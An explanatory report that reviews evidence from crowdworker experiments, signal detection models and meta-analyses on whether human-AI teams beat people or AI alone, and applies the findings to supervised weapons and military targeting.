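# Do human-AI teams beat AI alone? Evidence from medicine, security and aviation, and what it implies for targeting

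## What does it mean for a human-AI team to beat AI alone?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images and sensor data for targets, and some of their weapons can also carry out the attack. Many people think that AI targeting supervised by humans outperforms both soldiers without AI and fully autonomous weapons. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a person approving or supervising each engagement. The defence analyst Paul Scharre gave the idea of human-machine teams its best-known image, the centaur. According to the summary of his view in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023), teams of people and machines will usually fight better than either would alone.

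Testing whether a human-AI team beats the person requires a group of people working without AI, while testing whether it beats the AI requires scoring the AI's unedited output on the same cases. The second test usually takes little extra work because the output already exists, but most studies omit it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences between two conditions) from 420 papers in which people worked with and without generative AI. Only 171, under 9%, came with a score for the AI working alone. AI agents did the searching and extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so the exact count may be off, but not by enough to change the conclusion that such scores are rare.

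Lawyers who argue about autonomous weapons often make another comparison, between machines and soldiers. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. Marta Bo, a critic he is answering, objects that most militaries are building teams, so what matters is how they configure the team. Heller partly agrees and treats the effect of teaming as something to measure. Both have a point, so a serious test needs three scores: people alone, AI alone, and the two together, because knowing that a machine beats soldiers would not settle whether a person should supervise it.

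### Augmentation and synergy

A human-AI team is any arrangement in which a person and an AI system both influence one decision. "AI alone" means the same system's output used as the decision, with no human input on the case. If the team does better than the person alone, that is augmentation. If it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, that is synergy, which many papers call complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition out formally. Let L be the average error on a set of cases whose right answers are known. Then synergy requires

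L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

whereas augmentation requires only L(team) < L(human). Synergy therefore implies augmentation, and augmentation implies nothing about synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) explain the reason for the stricter standard in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Most people who promote human-AI systems, they write, assume that the combination beats both the human and the AI alone, because otherwise they would simply use the better of the two. They also accept that augmentation can be the right thing to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A government that has already decided never to field a fully autonomous weapon therefore needs to know only whether the AI helps its soldiers. But a government that defends human supervision on the ground that it makes targeting more accurate than full autonomy would is claiming synergy,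 and needs to provide evidence for that claim.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks that Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave to online crowdworkers in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). In one, people read hotel reviews and judged whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. In the other, they named the bird in a photograph, choosing from ten species.

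| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Augmentation and synergy |

On the reviews, the team scored 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone. A paper that left out the AI-alone result would have reported a success, and it would have been right that the team beat people alone. But anyone who only wanted the most reviews sorted correctly should have used the AI alone. On the birds, the team beat both people alone and the AI alone.

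The AI behind these numbers was a mock-up. Each participant judged 30 items, and the experimenters fixed the AI's answers so that 22 were right, which gives the 73%, though they told participants that the system was 90% accurate. They put most of the errors into two groups of five items each. Among the birds, these were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker; among the reviews, they were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. On the other 20 items the AI was right 95% of the time. If all 30 birds had been like those in the other 20, the AI would have scored 95% and would probably have been the stronger partner. Whether the human or the AI is better alone therefore depends on the mix of cases.

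Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw a note, on items from the weak groups, stating how often the AI was wrong on items of that type. The gaps Cabrera and colleagues report suggest that the 69% and the 90% both come from the people who had the notes. Participants who saw the AI's answer without notes did not improve significantly overall on either task, and on the woodpeckers they did worse than people with no AI. Each condition had about 25 people, and the bird result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), so these experiments are better as illustrations of the definitions than as evidence about teams in general.

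Heller ends his discussion of teaming with the rule that people should stay in the loop if autonomous weapons cannot be trusted, and be taken out if the weapons can be. Read loosely, the rule fits both tasks, since people were less accurate than the AI on reviews and more accurate on birds. It is less helpful when an AI is more accurate overall but fails on one recognisable kind of case. A person who reliably caught those failures, and otherwise deferred to the AI, would form a team with it that did better than either alone.

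### Which errors, and at what price

The percentages above are accuracies, the share of all cases judged correctly. Accuracy is a fair measure when real and harmless cases are about equally common and one mistake is as bad as another. Screening for cancer, searching bags and choosing targets seldom meet either condition. Suppose that a system examines 1,000 cases, of which 20 are real targets (tumours, bombs, frauds or enemy vehicles), with these invented results:

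| | System raises alarm | System passes as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence, the share of all cases that are real targets, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity, the share of real targets that the system detects, is 18 in 20, or 90%.
- Specificity, the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes as harmless, is 931 in 980, or 95%.
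- Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that turn out to be real targets, is 18 in 67, or about 27%.

Nearly three alarms in four are false, even though the system handles 95% of harmless cases correctly, because there are 49 harmless cases for every real one. If half of the 1,000 cases were real targets, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, a positive predictive value of 95%. The share of alarms that are correct therefore means little unless the prevalence is also known. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because at the original prevalence this system scores 94.9% and a machine that never raised an alarm would score 98%.

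Suppose a person now reviews the 67 alarms and rejects 35 of the 49 false ones and, by mistake, 3 of the 18 true ones. The team is left with 15 hits, 5 misses and 14 false alarms. Its accuracy rises to 98.1% and its positive predictive value to 52%, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%. The team has avoided 35 false alarms but added 3 misses, so it is better than the AI alone only if a miss is less than about twelve times as bad as a false alarm (35 divided by 3). At an airport, where a false alarm means opening a bag and a miss may mean a bomb on an aircraft, the AI alone is clearly preferable. In targeting, a false alarm can be an attack on a family in a car, while a miss is an enemy vehicle that drives on. That may also lead to deaths, but few people would consider it twelve times as bad as the attack, so in targeting the team is better.

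Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can make sense to keep people in a process that AI performs more accurately on average, provided that the people reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. They suggest composite measures that weight each kind of error by its expected harm. Whether people do reduce those errors has to be tested, because a reviewer who approves the disastrous alarm and cancels the harmless one makes the outcome worse.

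Ferrario and colleagues list further limits of testing whether a team beats both partners. The test is relative, so a human and a machine that both perform poorly can pass by doing slightly better together. A team can also pass on average while making more mistakes about one group of people. The test does not account for the size of the gain or the time, attention and training it requires. For a weapon that has seconds to respond, time may be the deciding factor. Because the test requires knowing the right answers, it applies only to past cases, and an operator cannot use it to decide whether to overrule the machine in a new one.

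### Five ways to share a decision

The arrangement between person and machine also limits which errors the team can correct. Research on human-AI teams covers five main arrangements, and a result from one may not hold in another.

In the most common experimental setup, the AI supplies an answer or a score, and a person sees it and makes the decision. Over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues worked more or less like this. In principle the person can correct any mistake the AI makes, but they can also replace any of its correct answers with a wrong one, which is how a team ends up doing worse than the AI alone.

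In independent double reading, the person and the AI judge the same case without seeing each other's verdict, and a fixed rule or a further reader settles disagreements. If the rule lets either verdict raise an alarm, the team will miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. Requiring both to agree will have the opposite effect.

Triage means using an algorithm's score to decide which cases people examine, and how closely. It saves labour, but a real target with a low score may get only a glance from a person, or no human attention. Deferral goes further by letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and passing the rest to a person. The team and the AI alone make the same decisions on the cases the AI keeps, so any difference between them must come from the cases it passes on.

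Under a human veto, the machine proposes or begins an action and a person can refuse or stop it. The reviewer with the 67 alarms had a veto, and could cancel alarms but not recover the 2 targets that the system never flagged. With only a veto, a team can at best match the machine's sensitivity, so it can improve on the machine only by preventing false alarms.

A supervised weapon resembles the veto most closely. Scharre's model case is C-RAM, an American system that uses radar and a computer-controlled Gatling gun to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to Sparrow and Henschke, it can engage targets without human supervision, but current doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". Similar systems have a human only "on the loop", able to intervene but not needed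 for the weapon to fire. Both are vetoes, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or too slow, C-RAM under its doctrine does not fire and misses the target, while the other kind of system fires anyway, possibly making a wrongful attack.

Official labels do not match this distinction exactly. A 2023 United States Department of Defense directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even where operators can override it. By that definition, many supervised weapons are autonomous. The White House has since ordered a review of the directive, so the labels may change. One machine can also move between categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s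 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an "operator on the loop", although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on engaging. Whatever the label, "AI alone" in a fair test has to mean the same weapon, on the same targets, with nobody able to stop it.

Software that recommends targets, by contrast, is meant to advise a human, who can also choose targets that are not on its list. Heller mentions two such systems, Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to generate targets. If officers in practice only accept or reject the targets on the list, they have only a veto. Most laboratory results concern advice, so they apply more directly to recommendation software used as intended than to a gun like C-RAM.

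## When can a team do better than its stronger member?

The reviewer in the invented example above cancelled 35 false alarms and 3 true ones. A technician could have got almost the same result without the reviewer by setting the machine to raise an alarm only on stronger evidence. So to find out whether a person adds anything, researchers need a measure that stays the same when the alarm threshold changes.

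Psychologists usually use d′ ("d-prime"). Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the model behind it. An observer reduces each case to one number, the strength of the evidence that it is a target. The numbers for harmless cases and for targets form two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for targets. d′ is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the curves. The observer raises an alarm whenever the number exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms and more misses but does not change d′.

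To calculate it from results, let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Then

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

The machine in the example had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so its d′ was 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. The reviewer's cancellations lowered it to about 2.86. If the technician had instead raised the machine's threshold until it gave 14 false alarms, the same number as the team, it would still have found about 77% of the targets, compared with the team's 75%. A stricter threshold could have done everything the reviewer did, so a fair test of a human veto should also score the AI at a threshold that gives the same number of false alarms.

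When targets and harmless cases are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between their averages, accuracy is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/2. A d′ of 2.0 means 84.1% of cases are judged correctly, and a d′ of 1.5 means 77.3%.

### The best possible combination

Suppose an AI has a d′ of 2.0 and a person has a d′ of 1.5. Call these a and b. Each gives every case an evidence score, with a standard deviation of 1, and a statistician adds the scores together using weights w and v. In the combined score, targets and harmless cases are wa + vb apart. The spread depends on r, the correlation between the two scores among cases of the same kind. A high r means that a harmless object that looks suspicious to the AI tends to look suspicious to the person too. This is the source of error correlation, the degree to which the two go wrong on the same cases. The team's d′ is the separation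 divided by the spread:

d′(team) = (wa + vb) / √(w² + v² + 2rwv)

If the errors are independent (r = 0), the best weights are in proportion to a and b, and the team's d′ is √(a² + b²). Here that is √(4 + 2.25), or 2.5. For any other r, the best weights are in proportion to a − rb and b − ra. Putting them into the formula gives

d′(team)² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.75, the team's squared d′ is (6.25 − 4.5) / 0.4375 = 4, so its d′ is 2.0, the same as the AI's. The person's weight, 1.5 − 0.75 × 2, has fallen to zero.

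It may help to think of evidence as a collection of equally useful clues, because d′ then grows with the square root of their number. If the AI has 16 clues, the person has 9 and they share none, the team has 25. The d′ values for the AI, the person and the team are then in the ratio 4 to 3 to 5, which fits values of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5. If the AI already has all nine of the person's clues, the team has only 16, and the correlation is 0.75. A person who is right 77% of the time can therefore be no help to an AI that is right 84% of the time, if the AI already has all the person's evidence.

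Setting the ideal weights requires knowing a, b and r. When these are unknown, a natural choice is to weight both opinions equally, which gives the results on the right of this table.

| Correlation r | Ideal weights: d′ (accuracy) | Equal weights: d′ (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 (89.4%) | 2.47 (89.2%) |
| 0.4 | 2.14 (85.8%) | 2.09 (85.2%) |
| 0.75 | 2.00 (84.1%) | 1.87 (82.5%) |

Equal weighting barely reduces the team's performance when the errors are independent. But when the errors are correlated at r = 0.75, it makes the team worse than the AI alone. The team and the AI perform equally well at a correlation of about 0.53.

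The ideal team gains nothing when the correlation r equals b/a, the ratio of the weaker member's d′ to the stronger's. That ratio falls as AI improves. If the AI's d′ rose to 4.0 and the person's stayed at 1.5, a correlation of 0.375 would be enough to remove the whole benefit. When r is above b/a, the formula gives a gain again, but only because the ideal weight on the weaker member becomes negative. The person's suspicion would then count as a reason to doubt the alarm, and an army seems unlikely to adopt such a rule.

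Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, worked out how an ideal group's performance depends on the number of observers, their individual sensitivities and the correlation between their observations. Researchers have used this ideal as an upper limit when assessing baggage screeners who work with an automated aid.

### Vetoes and second alarms

The formulas assume that the team can use the strength of each member's evidence. Many real teams use only each member's verdict, "alarm" or "no alarm". A human veto is an AND rule, because the team acts only if both the machine and the person raise the alarm. If an alarm from either one is enough, the team is using an OR rule.

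The same machine has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and it is paired with a person who has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. We assume their errors are independent. Under the AND rule, the team detects 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of targets. Both raise a false alarm on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmless cases, so specificity is 99.5%. Under the OR rule, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of targets, so sensitivity is 98%. Specificity is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 cases with 20 real targets.

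| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 95% | 18 | 49 |
| Person alone | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 |
| AND, independent errors | 72% | 99.5% | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| OR, independent errors | 98% | 85.5% | 19.6 | 142.1 |
| AND, greatest possible overlap | 80% | 95% | 16 | 49 |
| OR, greatest possible overlap | 90% | 90% | 18 | 98 |

If the errors are independent, the veto removes nine in ten false alarms and the team finds 72% of the targets. With a threshold strict enough to match the team's 99.5% specificity, the AI alone would find only about 64%.

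In the bottom two rows, the person makes every mistake the AI makes, plus some of their own. The veto now stops no false alarms, because the person wrongly flags the same 49 harmless cases, but it still cancels two correct alarms. On these numbers, the AI does worse with supervision than without it. Real pairs will fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires recording which cases each member got wrong, because their individual sensitivity and specificity are not enough to tell.

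The independent rows also assume that the person judges independently of the machine. Someone who knows that the machine has raised an alarm may be more inclined to see a target, which would make their errors more like the machine's.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which agreement is very valuable. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. If one of them flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient independently, it is 83.1%. Two sources that are each too weak to justify treatment can therefore justify it together. But requiring both flags usually means missing more cases, and here a hospital that did so would treat only 49% of the people who are ill (0.7 × 0.7).

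### Combining people and machines by statistics

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how correlated people and machines are in practice in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using pictures of everyday objects and animals. They distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as chair, truck and bear, at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images, each in four versions with different amounts of extra training on noisy pictures.

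Nobody saw anyone else's answer. A statistical model combined the answers in pairs (two people, two networks, or one of each). It used each person's label and confidence rating, and the probability each network gave to every category. The researchers tested the combinations on images not used to fit the model. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. At least four of the five networks were wrong on some images that all six people who saw them labeled correctly and confidently, and on other images the networks were right and people were wrong.

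A mixed pair could therefore beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks even when one member was less accurate than the other, but only if the two were fairly close in accuracy. AlexNet, for example, was sometimes too inaccurate for a person paired with it to beat two people. The formula above also gives the limits on this accuracy gap, and some limit remains even if the person and the network are completely uncorrelated.

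They defined complementarity by comparing the mixed pair with other pairs, whereas synergy here requires comparing it with each member alone. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021), a companion paper, makes that comparison using the noisy images and a second set of small photographs. On the small photographs, people misclassified 4.62% of images, one network 6.10%, and the combination 2.85%. On the noisy images, with a different network, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%, in the same order. These results show large synergy, though people and machines were nearly equal to begin with and the task was naming objects.

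Confidence makes it possible for a team to do better than its stronger member. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a weighted vote between two labels without confidence levels can never be more accurate than the better voter, because the voter with more weight wins every disagreement. A network's probabilities let the weight vary from case to case. In one of their examples, a person labelled a bear as a dog, the network gave "bear" a probability of 0.78, and the combination correctly chose bear.

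The network's probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that the network is right on about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. The researchers made a network more or less confident without changing any of its answers. When it was overconfident, the combination had roughly the network's own error rate, and when it was underconfident, roughly the person's. Between those extremes, the combination beat both. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that discarding the networks' confidence reduced accuracy on the noisiest images from 74.8% to 70.1%, while discarding people's confidence reduced it to 73.8%.

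These experiments show that people and image classifiers can have different information, and that a formula can extract it. They do not test whether a person who sees the AI's answer can do the same in their head, as users of most AI tools must.

### When the person does the combining

The 2026 model by Amin and colleagues is about that situation. They compare a person's average loss (the cost of their errors) without AI advice and with it, and prove that for common measures of loss

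loss(person alone) − loss(person with AI) = new information − cost of misuse

The new information in a piece of advice is the improvement a perfect reasoner would get from it, given everything the person already knows. The loss from misuse is the gap between the result of that perfect use and the result the person actually gets. If this loss is larger than the new information, the advice makes the person's decisions worse. A more accurate AI does not guarantee a better result, since its extra accuracy may come from clues the person already has.

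The misuse they study in detail is correlation neglect, treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it rests on the same information as one's own. For example, a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray and becomes fairly sure of a tumour, then an AI reports a tumour because of the same shadow, and the doctor becomes almost certain. In the example with d′ of 2.0 and 1.5, a person who knew exactly how good both were, but wrongly believed their errors to be independent, would reach a d′ of only 1.91 at r = 0.75, so correlation neglect alone would make the team worse than the AI.

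Amin and colleagues measure the overlap by λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, and assume that the person treats the AI's advice as completely independent of their own information. If λ is below one half, the person always does better with the advice than alone, however weak the AI is. If λ is above one half, advice from a weak AI makes the person do worse, because they count old clues twice and get few new ones. The team beats both members only within a certain range of AI quality, which shrinks as the overlap grows.

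Their formulas give concrete limits for a person whose own evidence is worth as much as their prior knowledge. In this model, an AI's quality is the number of clues it uses relative to the number the person uses.

| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | up to 1.55 times the person's clues | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
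| 0.85 | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

They also argue that λ stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI uses the same kinds of data. Better models would move a field along a row of the table, while a new sensor, or a person with a new source of information, could move it to a different row. An analyst who watches the same drone video as the AI is probably near the bottom row, while one who can also phone a patrol near the target may be near the top.

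According to the paper, automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. This conclusion depends mostly on how badly people handle shared evidence, because with perfect use, advice never makes a person worse and the AI alone never beats the team. Amin and colleagues cite several experiments in which people neglected correlation, one of them with radiologists. But in *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, people mostly allowed for correlation correctly, although they slightly misjudged its strength. Volunteers watched pairs of stars, replaced every 0.2 seconds, whose positions were correlated to varying degrees, and judged whether their source was on the left or the right of the screen. This task is very different from making a diagnosis or deciding on an air strike, but the result makes it risky to assume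 that everybody neglects correlation completely.

Two people can also combine their judgements well without a formula. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, 22 pairs of people looked for changes in a display. Individuals noticed 53% of the changes and pairs noticed 70%, with false alarms at about 1% for both. The pairs were also more sensitive than their better members. No AI took part, so this shows only that people can do this with a human partner.

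The model is purely theoretical. It covers estimates of a quantity, such as a temperature, rather than yes-or-no decisions, so its exact limits may not apply to targeting decisions. The paper lists measuring overlap in real fields as future work. It seems safer to conclude, as Steyvers and colleagues also do, that designers should make advice accurate and as independent as possible of what the person would have thought anyway.

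### Passing on the difficult cases

Deferral avoids the problem of combining opinions, because only one member decides each case. For a case x, let e_AI(x) be the chance that the AI is wrong and e_H(x) the chance that the person is. The team's error rate is the average of e_AI(x) over the cases that the AI keeps and e_H(x) over those it passes on. Ignoring the cost of the person's time, the best rule is to pass on a case whenever

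e_H(x) < e_AI(x)

A team that followed this rule perfectly could never do worse than its better member, and would beat both members if each were more reliable than the other on some cases. Correlation neglect would not arise as long as the person did not see the AI's answer.

In practice, nobody knows e_AI(x) or e_H(x) for a new case, so the system has to estimate them, usually from the AI's own confidence. Deferral therefore works only if that confidence is lower on the cases the AI gets wrong. The person must also be better than the AI on those cases, which being good on average doesn't guarantee.

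Suppose an AI evaluates 1,000 cases. Its confidence is high on 800, of which it gets 2% wrong, and low on the other 200, of which it gets 30% wrong. It passes those 200 to a person.

| Arrangement | Errors on 800 kept | Errors on 200 passed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Person wrong on 15% of the cases they get | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Person wrong on 35% of the cases they get | 16 | 70 | 86 |
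| AI's confidence is meaningless, person wrong on 15% | 61 | 30 | 91 |

In the second row, deferral removes 30 errors. The third row shows what happens if blurred or unusual cases are hard for both the person and the AI, so correlated errors can spoil deferral just as they spoil a veto. In the last row, the AI makes the same 76 errors when working alone, but its confidence is unrelated to them, so it passes 200 random cases to the person. Because the person is less accurate overall, the team does worse than the AI alone.

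The bird experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows what deferral could achieve when an AI's weakness is known. If their mock-up AI had left the ten wrens and woodpeckers to people, and people had named them at their overall rate of 81%, the team would have scored about 90%, against 73% for the AI alone. But people might well have done worse than 81% on woodpeckers. The AI would also have needed to recognise when it was looking at a woodpecker, and both kinds of woodpecker were among the birds it got wrong.

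Kerrigan and colleagues note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Recalibration can correct this on average, but it does not help when the system cannot distinguish a case it gets wrong from an easy one. In the table above, 16 such errors remain in the AI's share even if the person makes no mistakes, because the person never sees those cases.

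## What do meta-analyses find across fields?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give some idea of how often human-AI teams beat their stronger member. They need a common unit because one experiment may count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in estimated house prices.

The usual unit is Hedges' g. To compare teams with a baseline, subtract the baseline's average score from the teams' average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants' scores differ:

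g = J × (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small experiments' tendency to exaggerate differences. If teams average 69%, the AI scores 73% and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about −0.4. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But the same 4-point gap would give a g of about −0.8 if the standard deviation were 5 points, so a "large" effect may be a small difference in accuracy.

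For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
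| Team against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The human-AI teams beat people working alone (g = 0.64), with the average team doing better than roughly 74% of them. But the teams did significantly worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The middle row, which gets less attention, shows that on average the teams did no worse than the AI alone and may have done slightly better. This is consistent with the bottom row because people were the stronger member on some tasks and the AI on others. To beat the teams on average, somebody choosing between people and the AI would have had to know which was better at each task, and the experimenters learned that only by testing both.

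### Who is stronger alone

Teams beat both people and the AI when people were the stronger of the two (average g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (average g = −0.54). This split explains most of the overall loss. The AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and weighting the two averages accordingly gives −0.21, close to the reported −0.23. If researchers had chosen tasks so that people were stronger in half the comparisons, the same calculation would give −0.04. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose, and whether people or the AI are stronger at a task is a better guide to how a new team might do.

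Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possibility is that people give their own opinion too much weight. The previous section's formula for combining evidence, with a correlation of 0.4, shows the effect of a person always giving their own evidence three times the weight of the AI's. If the person has a d′ of 2.0 and the AI 1.5, the team reaches 2.13 and beats both. If the person has 1.5 and the AI 2.0, the team reaches only 1.85, which is better than the person but worse than the AI. The review does not establish which explanation is right, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that other research has found people relying on AI too much as well as too little. Under either explanation, adding a person to a more accurate AI is likely to make its decisions worse.

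Synergy also varied with the kind of task. Its average g was −0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose among set options or gave a number, and 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing text. The difference was statistically significant, but only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average was not clearly above zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think AI may help with creation because it can do the routine parts while people supply the ideas.

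Choosing a target is a decision task, and results for decisions varied widely. Yes-or-no decisions averaged −0.53, while choices among several categories averaged 0.11, which was not clearly different from zero. Tasks involving images averaged 0.07, and tasks involving numerical data averaged −1.08. An analyst who approves or rejects targets in drone video is making a yes-or-no decision about images, so two different averages apply, −0.53 and 0.07. The categories also overlap with each other and with whether the human or the AI was stronger alone, and the review does not separate their effects.

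### The same question with generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 review was older, such as image classifiers and simple statistical models. The review's automated update of October 2026 covers only generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) and shares almost no studies with the original. Vaccaro and colleagues again found that teams beat people alone, with an average g of 0.53 across all 1,955 effect sizes. They also found that teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an average g of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

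The second result comes from the 171 effect sizes that included the AI's own score. These came from 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation, and the experiments that scored the AI alone may have studied unusual tasks. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, which was still statistically significant, but the size of the loss is much less certain than its direction.

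AI agents running on OpenAI's models screened 15,495 records to find the papers, then extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an Anthropic model checked a separate 30 at each stage. The Anthropic model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted results. That is reassuring, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. If the 30 were typical, only about four contained a score for the AI alone, so the audit hardly tested the numbers behind the synergy result. The researchers add that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, and describe their own checks as a sanity check.

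### Explanations and division of labour

In the 2024 review, explanations from the AI made no significant difference to synergy, which averaged −0.25 for teams that received them and −0.21 for teams that didn't. The 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002) but reports no such link for synergy. Both results could be right, since an explanation may help a weak decision-maker without making the team better than the AI.

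Dividing the work looks more promising, though the evidence is thin. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their four effect sizes showed an average synergy of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

| Task | How they divided the work | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | Therapists comment on the features the AI uses, then the AI assesses | 75% | 87% | 93% |
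| Classifying images | The AI passes on images it expects a person to classify better | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts | The AI writes a draft, then a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

In the image experiment, deferral scored 9 points higher than the AI alone, even though people were less accurate than the AI on average. In the summarising experiment, people did best without help.

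By 2026 there were enough studies for a statistical test, and division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). More synergy may still mean only a smaller loss. The researchers tested many features of the studies without adjusting for the number of tests, and a p-value of 0.031 or lower would turn up by chance in about one of every 32 tests. They recommend treating these links as ideas for new experiments.

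### How well does the average loss hold up?

The results varied widely. In the 2024 review, chance differences between samples of participants could explain only about 2% of the variation in synergy. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 (variance 1.19), nearly five times the average loss. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive. Similarly, in the raw results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). Somebody planning a particular team can therefore learn little from the average of −0.23.

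The loss was also concentrated in the older studies:

| Year of publication | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| 2021 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| 2022 | 0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| 2023 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The studies from 2022 and 2023 provide just over half of the effect sizes and show no clear loss. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments that produce synergy. The effect size of −0.35 in the update makes a steady improvement less likely, although generative AI may be harder to work with than an image classifier.

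Crowdworkers, people recruited online for short paid tasks, supplied 164 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review, but it gives little evidence that their inexperience or lack of effort caused the loss. Their average synergy was lower than that of other participants (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant, and experts had the same average as non-experts. In the 2026 update, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did. There is some reason to expect AI to help professionals more, but little reason to expect professionals working with AI to outperform AI alone.

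Comparing the team with the better of two scores, the people's or the AI's, also makes the team look worse than it is. Suppose that people, an AI and the team each get 75% of cases right in the long run, and that an experiment uses 30 cases. Chance will typically move the AI's score about 8 points up or down. For simplicity, suppose the people and the team score exactly 75%. The baseline is then the AI's score whenever that is above 75%, and 75% otherwise, so it averages about 78%. A team that is as good as its members therefore appears about 3 points worse on average. With 500 cases, the bias would be less than 1 point.

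The experiments in the review varied about that much, from 15 cases to 500 images, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their model does not account for this source of error. The bias is greatest when the human and the AI are about equally good, and almost disappears when one is much better. It can't explain why teams gained when people were better than the AI, because it would have lowered those results too. But it probably accounts for some of the average loss, and nobody has worked out how much.

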